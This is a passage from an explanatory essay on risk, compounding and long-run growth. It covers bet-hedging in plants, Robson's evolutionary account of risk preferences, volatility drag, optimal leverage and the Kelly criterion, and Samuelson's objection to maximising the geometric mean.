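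Comparisons between species have supported the theory better. Siegmund and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Sonoran Desert annuals by Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable that found all three signs of bet-hedging. Species with more variable reproduction and better seed survival also germinated a smaller share of their seeds, as Cohen's model predicts. In that study too, models without crowding predicted more germination than the researchers observed. Seeds may also use rain or temperature as a clue to the coming season, which reduces the need to hedge. *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, by Gremer, Kimball and Venable, models this predictive germination together with bet-hedging in 12 species.

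### From offspring to attitudes to risk

In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) asked which attitude to risk would spread if people inherited it from their parents. In a fixed environment, where each person's risks are independent of everyone else's, the type that maximises its expected number of offspring spreads. That type behaves as expected utility theory requires, and the utility of food or other goods is the expected number of offspring they lead to. It may still dislike gambling with food, since a second meal usually adds less to the number of offspring than the first. When the environment varies, selection favours people who are less averse to independent risks than to risks that affect everyone together.

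Suppose members of one type each toss their own fair coin every generation and have 4 offspring on heads and 1 on tails. Members of another type all share a single toss, and each has 5 offspring on heads and 1 on tails. The shared toss gives an individual more offspring on heads and the same number on tails. But a large population of the first type grows by a factor of 2.5 per generation, the arithmetic mean of 4 and 1. The second type grows in the long run by a factor of about 2.24, the geometric mean of 5 and 1, so selection favours the first type. Robson proved that preferring separate risks to shared ones in this way can violate expected utility theory.

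No utility function that depends only on a person's own outcome, and rises with it, can rank the private coin higher, and neither can a rule that maximises the time-average growth of each person's own wealth. If the same numbers multiplied one person's money, it would grow in the long run by a factor of 2 per round with the private coin and 2.24 with the shared one. The private coin does better in evolution because the next generation descends from the lucky and the unlucky together. Separate fortunes combine this way only if people share their gains and losses. Robson's argument also concerns which preferences would have spread, and it leaves open whether a person today has good reason to follow them.

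Even for shared risks, selection need not give everyone the same preference. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) gives an example in which each person can have one offspring for certain or take a shared gamble that gives 4 or 0.25 with equal probability. If everyone makes the same choice, the population's long-run growth factor is 1 either way. If half of the people gamble in every generation, the factor is 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, and its geometric mean is 1.25. The cautious half limits the population's losses in bad generations, as dormant seeds do for Cohen's plant. Logarithmic utility is best when everyone must have the same preferences, but a mixed population can grow faster. In Heller and Nehama's simulations, a population with values of η spread evenly between 0 and 2 achieved 99.85% of the highest possible growth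 rate.

Robson's result depends partly on how the model treats time. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a continuous-time model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which birth and death rates do not depend on age. If the population grows at rate r₁ half of the time and at r₂ the other half, its long-run growth rate is the average of the two, so shared variation in these rates does not lower long-run growth. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, treat natural disasters separately because they cut the population instantly. Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference between shared and private risk generally returns once fertility or mortality depends on age. A long childhood before reproduction has roughly the same effect as separate generations. In their models, private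 risk is usually but not always better than shared risk.

Robson and Robalino argue that only evidence about actual preferences can settle which model is closer to the truth, and they report an experiment that Robalino ran with Ryan Oprea. Subjects chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, and a laser then fired at a random height. They earned nothing if it hit the stack and a fixed amount per box if it missed. A subject who cared only about expected earnings would therefore choose 25. Subjects who played alone chose 19.5 on average. Subjects took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser, although their own odds were unchanged.

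Subjects might have been reluctant to gamble on behalf of others, so in a second version they chose only for themselves, after seeing the other people's stacks, but still shared the laser. They again took less risk than when alone. The extra caution disappeared in a third version, where their own stack hung from the ceiling and they tended to win when the others lost. This pattern fits an aversion to shared risk, but the effect was small. In the version where subjects chose for everyone, the estimated exponent of their utility function, which would be 1 for someone indifferent to risk, fell from 0.738 by 0.0118. Robson and Robalino compare that to the difference in risk aversion between men and women in the experiment. An inherited or learned concern with doing better than other people could produce the same pattern.

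## How volatility lowers long-run growth

Coin tosses and annual harvests change wealth or population size in separate steps, but a share price can move at any moment, so economists usually describe it with a continuous model called geometric Brownian motion. In this model, the drift μ (mu) is the constant rate at which expected wealth grows, and the volatility σ (sigma) is a constant that measures the size of the random fluctuations. In the long run, a single history grows at the lower rate μ − σ²/2. Lewontin and Cohen's approximation for how much a varying environment lowers long-run growth has the same form, and it is exact in geometric Brownian motion.

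### Where the half-variance comes from

Over a very short time dt, the model changes wealth x by

dx = x(μ dt + σ dW),

where dW is a normally distributed random amount with mean zero and variance dt. Mathematicians derive the long-run growth rate with Itô's formula, a rule of calculus for random processes, but a series of small coin tosses leads to the same answer.

Divide a year into n equal steps. In each step, wealth is multiplied by either

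1 + μ/n + σ/√n or 1 + μ/n − σ/√n,

with equal probability. The square root is there because the variances of independent steps add up. Each step has a variance of σ²/n, so n of them give σ² for the year.

The random parts average to zero, so the expected growth factor per step is 1 + μ/n. Over a year of n steps, the expected factor is (1 + μ/n)^n, which approaches e^μ as the steps get shorter. Expected wealth therefore grows at rate μ, whatever the volatility.

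A single long history has about as many upward steps as downward ones. One of each multiplies wealth by

(1 + μ/n)² − σ²/n,

which is very close to 1 + (2μ − σ²)/n when n is large. That is the growth over two steps, so each step contributes (μ − σ²/2)/n, and a year contributes μ − σ²/2. For example, a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original amount. This is a loss of 4% over two steps, or about 2% per step, and half of 0.2² is also 2%.

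An asset with a drift of 6% a year and a volatility of 20% has a time-average growth rate of 6% − 2% = 4%. The formulas above give almost the same rates with monthly steps (n = 12), at 5.99% for expected wealth and 4.00% for a typical history.

### Rare histories and the expected value

If starting wealth is 1, the logarithm of wealth after t years in this model is normally distributed with mean (μ − σ²/2)t and standard deviation σ√t. Median wealth is e^((μ − σ²/2)t) and expected wealth is e^(μt). Wealth exceeds its expected value only if its logarithm is more than σ√t/2 standard deviations above the mean, which becomes less likely every year.

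The histories that supply most of the expected value are rarer still. Each history contributes to expected wealth in proportion to its probability multiplied by its final wealth. A history z standard deviations above the mean log wealth has probability density proportional to e^(−z²/2) and wealth proportional to e^(σ√t z). Multiplying the two gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on z = σ√t. Half of the expected wealth therefore comes from histories more than σ√t standard deviations above the mean log wealth.

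| Years | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Histories above the expected value | Top share of histories that supplies half of expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 46% | 42% |
| 25 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 31% | 16% |
| 100 | 403 | 55 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 2.3% | 0.003% |

The figures are for the asset with 6% drift and 20% volatility, and greater volatility speeds up the process. In *Lecture 4*, Young (2009) imagines a broker offering a stock that each year doubles with probability 3/8 or halves with probability 5/8. The broker can truthfully advertise an expected gain of one sixteenth a year, which compounds to a factor of 6.16 over 30 years. Only about 2.5% of possible histories do that well, and only 11% at least break even. In Young's extreme case, each factor is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The expected value of the product is always 1, but after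 N factors, all but one of the 2^N possible sequences give zero.

In *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, Peters and Adamou (2018) justify using geometric Brownian motion partly on the grounds that, by the central limit theorem, many other multiplicative processes resemble it after enough time. As with Lewontin and Cohen's populations, the model approximates typical histories of these processes better than it approximates their expected value.

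### How long a group follows the expected value

The two growth rates describe two limits, an infinitely large group and an infinitely long time. Real groups and lifetimes are finite, so it matters how large the group or how long the time must be before each rate is a good approximation.

Consider N players whose wealth follows independent histories and who never share their gains. The luckiest of them will be roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean in log wealth. The group's average stays near the expected value while the group is likely to contain some of the histories that supply it, which are centred σ√t standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two equal gives the time at which this stops:

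t = 2 ln N / σ².

At 20% volatility, this time is about 230 years for 100 players and 691 years for a million. Multiplying the group by 10,000 only triples the time, because the time grows with the logarithm of the group size. Peters and Klein report that Sidney Redner argued in 1990 that the group size needed to see expected-value behaviour rises exponentially with time. Peters and Adamou obtained the formula by noticing that the group average has the same mathematical form as a quantity in the random energy model, which physicists use to study disordered magnets.

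For the standard coin, σ² is about 0.21 per round, so the formula gives roughly 88 rounds for 10,000 players. This fits Collins's simulation of 10,000 players. Their mean wealth was still of the same order of magnitude as the expected value after 100 rounds but had collapsed by round 1,000.

The group average starts to depart from the expected value well before the time the formula gives. Peters and Klein simulated groups of up to 1,024 histories with a drift of 5% and σ² of 0.2. With these values, expected wealth grew by 5% per unit of time while a typical history shrank by 5%. Starting from a wealth of 1, the median average for a group of N histories first differed from the expected value by 1 after about 9.5 + 3.9 ln N units of time. For 1,000 histories this is about 36 units, whereas the formula gives 69. At 36 units the expected value was about 6, so the group was short by roughly a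 sixth.

Beyond this transition, every finite group eventually grows at the rate of a single history. Peters and Klein's proof uses the fact that a group's average cannot exceed its largest member. The luckiest history's random gain in log wealth increases only with the square root of time, so over a long enough period it adds almost nothing to the growth rate.

Peters and Adamou also derived an exact expression for what happens in between. Let each player's share of the group's total wealth be s₁, s₂ and so on. The expected growth rate of the group's average, measured in logarithms, is

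μ − (σ²/2) × the expected value of (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²).

When everyone has the same wealth, the sum of squared wealth shares is 1/N, so a large group grows at almost μ. As wealth becomes concentrated, the group's total depends more on one player's luck, and its growth slows. If one player owns nearly everything, the sum is close to 1 and the group's growth rate is almost half the variance below μ. In Collins's group, the richest player held 70% of the wealth after 100 rounds, which alone made the sum at least 0.49.

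Peters and Klein connect the gap between the two growth rates to the Theil index, a standard measure of inequality. In an infinitely large population whose members all follow the model, the index rises by σ²/2 per year, which is exactly that gap. Peters and Adamou add that gross domestic product, as an aggregate, can therefore grow faster than a typical person's wealth.

The same calculation applies to diversification, or spreading money over many assets. An investor who buys equal amounts of 100 independent assets and then leaves them alone holds a group average with N = 100. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 of them protect an investor less than 100 independent assets would.

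### How long one player must wait

A single player never goes through a period in which wealth reliably follows the expected value. At first, chance dominates. If g is the time-average growth rate, the trend moves log wealth by gt and the noise typically moves it by σ√t. The trend becomes as large as the noise after

t = σ²/g².

In *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, Peters (2009) treats this time as a minimum investment horizon and calls anything shorter gambling. For the standard coin it is about 76 rounds, after which a player still has a 15% chance of being ahead. For the asset with 20% volatility and 4% growth it is 25 years.

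| Years held | Chance of being below the starting amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 25 | 16% |
| 100 | 2% |

The time-average growth rate is a poor guide to how much an investor will have after a year or even a decade. Median wealth in this model grows at exactly that rate, μ − σ²/2, at every horizon. Expected wealth is higher, but over these periods it exceeds the median by much less than the spread of outcomes. With annual volatility of 20%, the half-variance lowers the median by 2% after one year, while a typical random movement is 20%. The gap between the logarithms of expected and median wealth takes 100 years to reach one standard deviation of log wealth.

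Over a long enough period, wealth will almost certainly grow at close to its long-run average rate, but a person with a short horizon cannot rely on this. They have to compare whole distributions of outcomes, and ranking these by the median may lead to a different choice than ranking them by the mean.

### Borrowing to invest

Volatility lowers long-run growth most for investors who borrow, because the reduction rises with the square of leverage. Leverage is the value of an investor's holding in a risky asset divided by the investor's own wealth. At leverage 0.5, half of the investor's wealth is in the asset and half earns interest. At leverage 2, an investor with $100 borrows another $100 and holds $200 of the asset.

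If the interest rate is r and the asset's drift exceeds it by m, leverage l gives an expected growth rate of r + lm and a volatility of lσ. The time-average growth rate is therefore

g(l) = r + lm − l²σ²/2.

With an interest rate of 2%, an excess drift of 4% and a volatility of 20%, the asset is the same one as before.

| Leverage | Growth of expected wealth | Volatility | Half-variance | Time-average growth |
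|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 14% | 60% | 18% | −4% |

Expected wealth always grows faster with more borrowing, so someone who maximised it would borrow without limit. The time-average growth rate has a peak, at

l = m/σ²,

which is 1 in this example. Doubling the optimal leverage brings growth back down to the interest rate, so the investor takes twice the asset's risk for the long-run growth of a bank deposit. Above a leverage of about 2.41, a typical investor loses money in the long run.

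The optimal leverage is the continuous form of the Kelly fraction, a formula the economist Robert Merton published in 1969. Peters's contribution was to explain it by the difference between the two averages. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, shows that Kelly's rule prescribes the same leverage as mean-variance optimisation, Harry Markowitz's 1952 method of weighing expected return against variance. Peters points out that maximising the growth rate, which is the drift minus half the variance, does not contradict Markowitz. In Markowitz's theory the weight on variance depends on the investor's taste for risk, whereas Peters derives it from the effect of compounding.

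Investors often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the excess drift divided by the volatility. Leverage multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio in the example is 0.2 at every positive leverage in the table, even where typical investors lose money. Peters warned after the 2008 financial crisis that anyone who relied on the ratio alone would miss the danger of borrowing too much.

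The waiting times are long here too. An investor at leverage 2 has a 38% chance of being ahead of one at leverage 1 after ten years, and a 16% chance after a hundred. Peters argues that exceeding the optimum brings no benefit even in the short term, because chance dominates the results. In the model, exceeding the optimum does lower the median at every horizon, but it also raises the chance of a very large gain. An investor who exceeds it because they want that chance has not made an arithmetical mistake.

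Keeping leverage constant requires frequent trading. If the asset falls by 10%, the investor with $200 of it and a $100 debt has $80 of equity left, and must sell $20 of the asset to return to leverage 2. The formula assumes that trading is continuous and free, that borrowers pay the same interest rate that savers earn, that investors know the drift and volatility, and that prices never jump. Peters expects these simplifications to make the calculated optimum too high for real investors.

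The best leverage depends on the excess drift, so it does not change when the drift of every asset falls by the same amount. Frøseth (2026), in *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification*, applies this to a tax that takes a fixed share of all wealth every year. In the example, a 1% tax would lower growth from 4% to 3% at leverage 1 and from 2% to 1% for a bank deposit, but would not change the volatility, the half-variance or the best leverage. The result fails if the authorities value some assets below their market price, or if owners have to sell illiquid assets. Such sales can raise volatility as well as lower growth.

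### Do markets settle at a leverage of one?

Peters guessed in 2009 that the optimal leverage of a real stock market would tend towards 1. In *Leverage efficiency* (2011), Peters and Adamou developed this guess into the hypothesis that no investor without private information can beat the market over the long run simply by borrowing to invest or by keeping some money in the bank.

Peters and Adamou propose a feedback that pushes optimal leverage, m/σ², back toward the range from 0 to 1. If it is above 1, investors borrow to buy shares, which raises share prices and interest rates and so reduces the excess drift, m. Lenders also force indebted investors to sell when prices fall, which raises the volatility, σ. Both effects lower m/σ². If optimal leverage is negative, investors borrow shares to sell them, which pushes optimal leverage up. Between 0 and 1 there is no such feedback, but they give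 other reasons for expecting a value of 1, such as trading costs and governments' wish to keep investment attractive.

One test of the idea used daily values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from August 1955 to March 2017 to calculate what an investor would have earned at each constant leverage, with daily rebalancing. The best leverage was 1.17 when borrowing and lending rates were equal and trading was free, and 1.00 when borrowers paid a higher rate and each trade cost 0.2% of its value. The growth rates followed the model's curve closely at moderate leverage, but any investor at 4.89 or above would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.47%.

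The result of 1.17 is close to the prediction, but 62 years is a short record. In the model, an estimate of the optimal leverage from T years of data has a standard error of 1/(σ√T). With the fitted volatility of 15.7%, this is about 0.8, so a 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 2.8. Peters and Adamou regard the result as significant support because the standard error falls below 1 after about 40 years. But the data are compatible with a true optimum of 0 or 2, and cutting the standard error to 0.4 would take about 250 years of data.

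Their other evidence adds less than it seems to. They found that estimates of optimal leverage from shorter periods scattered as widely as the model predicts, and took this as strong confirmation that markets have the volatility needed for stability. But the predicted scatter does not depend on the true optimum, so the same agreement would appear if the optimum were 2. They also offer a solution to the equity premium puzzle, the difficulty of explaining why shares have outgrown safe assets by so much. If the optimum is 1, shares should outgrow deposits by half of the excess drift, or 1.4% a year, and the measured figure was 1.7%. This result follows algebraically from an optimum near 1, so it is not independent evidence.

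The figure is exactly 1.00 largely because of the costs. When borrowers pay more than savers earn, the optimal leverage is exactly 1 for a range of markets. In the earlier example, if borrowing cost 4% while deposits still paid 2%, leverage 1 would be best for any excess drift between 4% and 6%. Peters and Adamou accept that costs have this effect, and base their argument mainly on the calculation without costs.

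Dividends may be a larger problem. Peters and Adamou describe the index values as adjusted for dividends, but their figures imply that shares grew by about 6.6% a year. That is close to the growth of the index without dividends, which rose from a little over 40 to about 2,370. Dividends added roughly 3% a year, and including them would raise the estimated optimum to about 2.4, which is within two standard errors of 1 but no longer looks like a confirmation. Survivorship biases the estimate upward instead, as Peters and Adamou acknowledge, because the index replaces failing companies with successful ones, which makes shares look better.

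A later version of *Leverage efficiency* adds prices for Bitcoin, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund, and reports that they support the hypothesis. Steady gains like those Madoff invented imply a very high optimal leverage, so an extreme value can be a reason for suspicion. Detecting an extreme value is much easier than showing that optimal leverage in ordinary markets returns to 1.

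Standard economics can also produce a growth-optimal leverage near 1 without giving long-run growth a special role. Whenever one investor borrows a dollar, another lends it, so investors as a whole must hold the market at a leverage of 1. An investor with isoelastic utility puts a share m/(ησ²) of their wealth into the risky asset, a textbook rule that Frøseth also derives. If all investors have the same η, prices must adjust until this share equals 1, and the growth-optimal leverage m/σ² then equals η. A leverage near 1 would mean that investors are about as cautious as someone with logarithmic utility.

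On this account, optimal leverage could remain above 1 indefinitely. If it were 2, an investor with η = 3 would still keep a third of their money in the bank, and the borrowing that drives Peters and Adamou's feedback would not begin. Their mechanism requires enough investors willing to borrow whenever borrowing raises long-run growth, and the number of such investors cannot be inferred from index prices alone.

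## Betting for the fastest growth, and Samuelson's objection

Gamblers choosing how much to stake face the same problem as investors choosing how much to borrow. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, solved it for a gambler who can bet repeatedly on favourable terms. A gambler who always stakes the share of wealth Kelly derived, known as the Kelly fraction, will almost surely overtake anyone who keeps to a different share. Economists have mostly accepted this mathematics, but many deny that it determines how much anyone should bet.

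### Kelly's gambler

Kelly imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire while other people are still offering even money on them. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything and will double their capital with each game. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still maximises expected capital, but the gambler loses everything on the first false message. Kelly wrote that such a gambler "would be broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely".

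Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time, and the gambler stakes a share f of current capital on each game. A win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the time-average growth rate is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

A slightly larger stake raises growth through the wins and lowers it through the losses. The two effects balance at the maximum, where

0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f),

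which gives f = 0.2. A gambler who stakes 20% each time has a growth rate of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 2% per round. For any favourable even-money bet, the Kelly fraction is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Time-average growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 1.5% |
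| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

Above a stake of about 39%, the gambler's capital shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

The same method works for the coin that multiplies whatever a player exposes to it by 1.5 or 0.6. If the player exposes a share s of their wealth and holds back the rest, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

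(1 + 0.5s)(1 − 0.4s) = 1 + 0.1s − 0.2s²,

which is largest at s = 0.25. Staking a quarter of wealth gains 12.5% on heads and loses 10% on tails. A pair of rounds then gains 1.25%, or about 0.6% per round. At a stake of one half, wealth breaks even in the long run, and at any larger stake it shrinks. After 100 rounds, the median player who stakes a quarter has 1.86 times the starting amount.

Kelly wanted to give a practical meaning to the rate at which a channel carries information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had defined in 1948. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits per message, and the gambler's capital grows by a factor of 2^0.029 per game, which is the same 2% growth.

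With more than two outcomes, the fastest growth can require a bet that loses money on average. Suppose three horses have winning chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a winning dollar returns $2, $3 and $5, including the stake. A dollar on the second horse returns 90 cents on average. By Kelly's formula, the gambler should still stake 10% of their capital on it, along with 30% on the favourite and nothing on the third horse. The second bet reduces the loss if the second horse beats the favourite, which makes a larger stake on the favourite worthwhile. Growth rises to 2.7% per race, from 2.0% when betting on the favourite alone.

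Kelly explained that he maximised the expected logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. He said this had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. He also described a case where the rule does not hold. If the gambler's wife allows him a dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because his results then add up instead of compounding. Kelly conceded that in a game that stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares having a fortune with being broke.

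### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared only gamblers who always bet the same shares of their wealth. The Kelly bettor chooses stakes that maximise the expected logarithm of wealth in each round. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman compared this bettor's strategy with every other possible strategy, including those that change the stakes based on earlier results. He assumed that rounds are independent and have the same finite set of outcomes, that the bettor knows the probabilities and odds, and that money is infinitely divisible. He called a game favourable if some strategy makes wealth grow without limit with probability one, and showed that this is possible only if the Kelly bettor's growth rate is positive.

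Breiman proved that if a rival starts with the same wealth as the Kelly bettor, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges with probability one to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. This holds for unfavourable games too.

He then compared the Kelly bettor with a rival who never risks losing everything. In each round, the rival's expected change in log wealth falls short of the maximum by some amount, possibly zero. He showed that the Kelly bettor's lead grows without limit, with probability one, if and only if these shortfalls add up to infinity. A rival who always stakes some other fixed share has the same positive shortfall in every round, so the total is infinite. A rival who departs from the Kelly fraction only in the first ten rounds may stay ahead for ever.

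The expected ratio is a weak test by itself. On the 60/40 bet, a win multiplies the ratio by (1 + f)/1.2 and a loss multiplies it by (1 − f)/0.8. The expected ratio after one round is therefore

0.6(1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4(1 − f)/0.8 = 1

for every stake f, and it stays at 1 however long play continues. This is true even of a rival who stakes everything and soon has nothing, because a few extremely lucky histories keep the average up.

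Breiman's third result is that in a favourable game, as a wealth target rises without limit, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. Kelly's expected time can exceed another strategy's only by less than some fixed number of rounds, whatever the target. The proof requires that the Kelly bettor's possible changes in log wealth are not all whole multiples of a single number, which is true of most ordinary games. On the 60/40 bet, multiplying wealth by 100 takes roughly 230 rounds on average with the Kelly fraction and 310 with half of it.

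A gambler who wants to reach a target wealth by a deadline can often do better with a strategy other than Kelly's. For example, doubling one's money in a single even-money bet requires staking all of it. *A Comment on Geometric Mean Portfolios* corrected a 1977 paper's claim that Kelly portfolios maximise the chance of exceeding a given wealth in a fixed time. Breiman found the strategy that does maximise that chance in coin tossing. He proved that the difference between its probability of success and Kelly's shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows, whatever the target.

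The theorems do not specify how soon the Kelly bettor pulls ahead. After 100 rounds of the 60/40 bet, the Kelly bettor has a 70% chance of being richer than someone who stakes 10% each round, and after 1,000 rounds the chance is 94%. After 1,000 tosses of the 1.5/0.6 coin, the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half the Kelly fraction is still only about 80%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the long run can be "quite long" in risky situations, such as many business ventures, but a moderate number of plays may be enough when risk is low.

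### Samuelson's reply

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson agreed that a Kelly bettor, who maximises the geometric mean, is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence of bets with more wealth than one who uses another strategy. But he called it a "false corollary" that the Kelly strategy is therefore the best, or close to the best, for some large but finite number of rounds.

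A strategy can have a 99% chance of finishing ahead of another and still give lower expected utility, if its losses or missed gains in the remaining 1% of cases are large enough. Adding rounds makes such cases rarer but the losses or missed gains in them larger. Samuelson had raised a similar point in 1963, after a colleague refused a single favourable bet but offered to accept 100 of them. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, he objected that the colleague would be exchanging a likely small loss for an unlikely but much larger one.

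Samuelson's counterexample uses isoelastic utility with η different from 1. The expected utility of wealth after T rounds then depends on the expected value of W(T)^(1−η). Wealth is a product of independent factors, so for a fixed stake this expected value is the one-round value raised to the power T. The best stake for one round is therefore also the best for any number of rounds. Varying the stake between rounds does not help, because the best stake in the last round is the same at every level of wealth, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

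For the 60/40 bet, the best stake satisfies

0.6(1 + f)^(−η) = 0.4(1 − f)^(−η), or (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/η).

| η | Best stake | Expected wealth after 100 rounds, from a start of 1 | Median wealth | Chance that the Kelly bettor is richer after 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 1,654 | 1.1 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 20% | 50 | 7.5 | – | – |
| 2 | 10% | 7.4 | 4.5 | 70% | 94% |

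A chooser with η = 2 has the utility function 1 − 1/x and so wants to minimize the expected value of 1/x. After one round at the Kelly stake, this is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, the same as from not betting. After 1,000 rounds it is still 1. This person would have a 99.9% chance of coming out ahead with Kelly's rule, yet would be indifferent between the whole series of bets and not betting, because of the few histories that end in heavy losses. At their own preferred stake of 10%, just 100 rounds are worth as much to them as a certain 2.8-fold increase in wealth. The same indifference to betting at the Kelly stake occurs with any bet on which the Kelly bettor stakes only part of their wealth, because it follows from the condition that defines the Kelly fraction.

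The bolder chooser with η = 0.5 rejects the rule because the Kelly stake is too small for them. Using it for 100 rounds would be as bad for them as giving up 61% of their starting wealth and then betting as they prefer. The equivalent loss grows with every further round.

Samuelson traced the error to the variance. In a passage that Carr and Cherubini (2022), in *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios*, quote, he says that Kelly's rule has the "essential defect" of keeping the mean of log wealth and discarding its variance. Under geometric Brownian motion, if log wealth has a mean of gt and a variance of s²t after time t, an isoelastic chooser values the prospect as highly as certain growth at the rate

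g + (1 − η)s²/2.

Time does not appear in this formula, because the mean and the variance grow in the same proportion. Over a long period, the variation in the average growth rate disappears by the law of large numbers. But people spend wealth rather than an average growth rate, and the spread of final wealth keeps increasing.

Samuelson showed that isoelastic choosers with η above 1 reject Kelly's rule even over long horizons, although their utility is bounded above. If utility is also finite at zero wealth, the Kelly fraction may be the best fixed fraction to bet, but in the limit many nearby fractions do equally well. The optimal fraction varies with wealth and is usually larger than Kelly's when the bettor is poor and smaller when the bettor is rich.

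Other economists had proposed using both the mean and the variance of log wealth, because log wealth becomes approximately normal after many rounds. Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, rejected this proposal too. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, summarises their argument as a technical criticism of taking utility to the limit of infinite time. Neither the mean of log wealth nor the mean and variance together give a criterion consistent with expected utility.

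The 60/40 bet shows how the normal approximation fails. For a chooser with η = 2 who bets the Kelly stake, the formula above gives a growth rate of about 0.04% per round, but the true value is exactly zero. Over 1,000 rounds, the formula implies that the bets are worth as much as a certain 50% gain in wealth, when they are worth nothing to this chooser. With more rounds, the bell curve fits typical histories better, but expected utility can depend on the tails, as the expected size of Lewontin and Cohen's populations does.

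Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), written in very short words. He concedes in the first sentence that someone who maximises the mean log of wealth will, with odds approaching certainty, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

### The answers of Kelly's defenders

William Ziemba, a finance professor who used Kelly's rule in futures trading and horse racing, corresponded with Samuelson about it between 2006 and 2008. Samuelson's letters described three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, with η equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. Each chooses how much to put into a share that is equally likely to multiply the money invested by 4 or by one quarter. Heller and Nehama used the same gamble. Tom invests everything, Dick half and Harriet two ninths.

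Dick bets the Kelly fraction, and his wealth grows by 25% per period in the long run, while Tom's long-run growth rate is zero. Samuelson agreed that Dick's chance of retiring richer than Tom or Harriet approaches one. But he denied that the harm to either of them from copying Dick would fade over many periods: "No such Limit Theorem is valid."

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson was right in theory but defends the rule as a practical one. He illustrates both its appeal and its danger with a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. In each of 1,000 runs, gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar staked.

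| | Kelly fraction | Half the Kelly fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final wealth | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that finished ahead | 87% | 95% |
| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

The worst Kelly run lost more than 98% of the starting money over 700 favourable bets, without borrowing. Ziemba says this confirms Samuelson's warning that even a very long series of good bets can end badly.

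Harry Markowitz gave a more direct answer in work from 1976 that Ziemba quotes. He noted that, with probability one, the Kelly investor stays ahead forever after some point, and he thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run. But he did not think this meant that an investor with a finite life and money to spend should adopt the rule. He also identified an assumption about utility on which the dispute depends. Samuelson is right if the utility of final wealth stays the same as the horizon lengthens, but Kelly's rule becomes optimal in the limit if people instead have a fixed utility for the growth rate they achieve.

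These assumptions imply very different preferences. Growing at 2% per round instead of 1.5% makes a person about 5% richer after 10 rounds and about 150 times as rich after 1,000. Someone who cares only about the growth rate values both improvements equally. That may suit a fund manager whose clients compare annual returns, but it is an odd way to value a pension. Markowitz's answer identifies preferences that would justify Kelly's rule over a long horizon, but gives no reason to have them.

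David Luenberger took a similar approach in 1993 by studying investors who care only about the infinite tail of their wealth history, so no finite part of it matters to them. The simplest preferences of this kind lead to maximising expected log wealth, and more complex ones lead to a trade-off between the mean and variance of log wealth. As Ziemba remarks, the limiting results have little bearing on most uses of the rule, which involve long but finite periods.

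Many of the rule's supporters stake less than the full Kelly fraction. On the 60/40 bet, staking half the fraction gives about three quarters of the growth with about half the volatility. A person with η = 2 would choose almost exactly this stake. Ziemba describes an investor, Mohnish Pabrai, who believed that a company's shares had an 80% chance of at least doubling and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly fraction was 97.5%, but Pabrai invested 10%.

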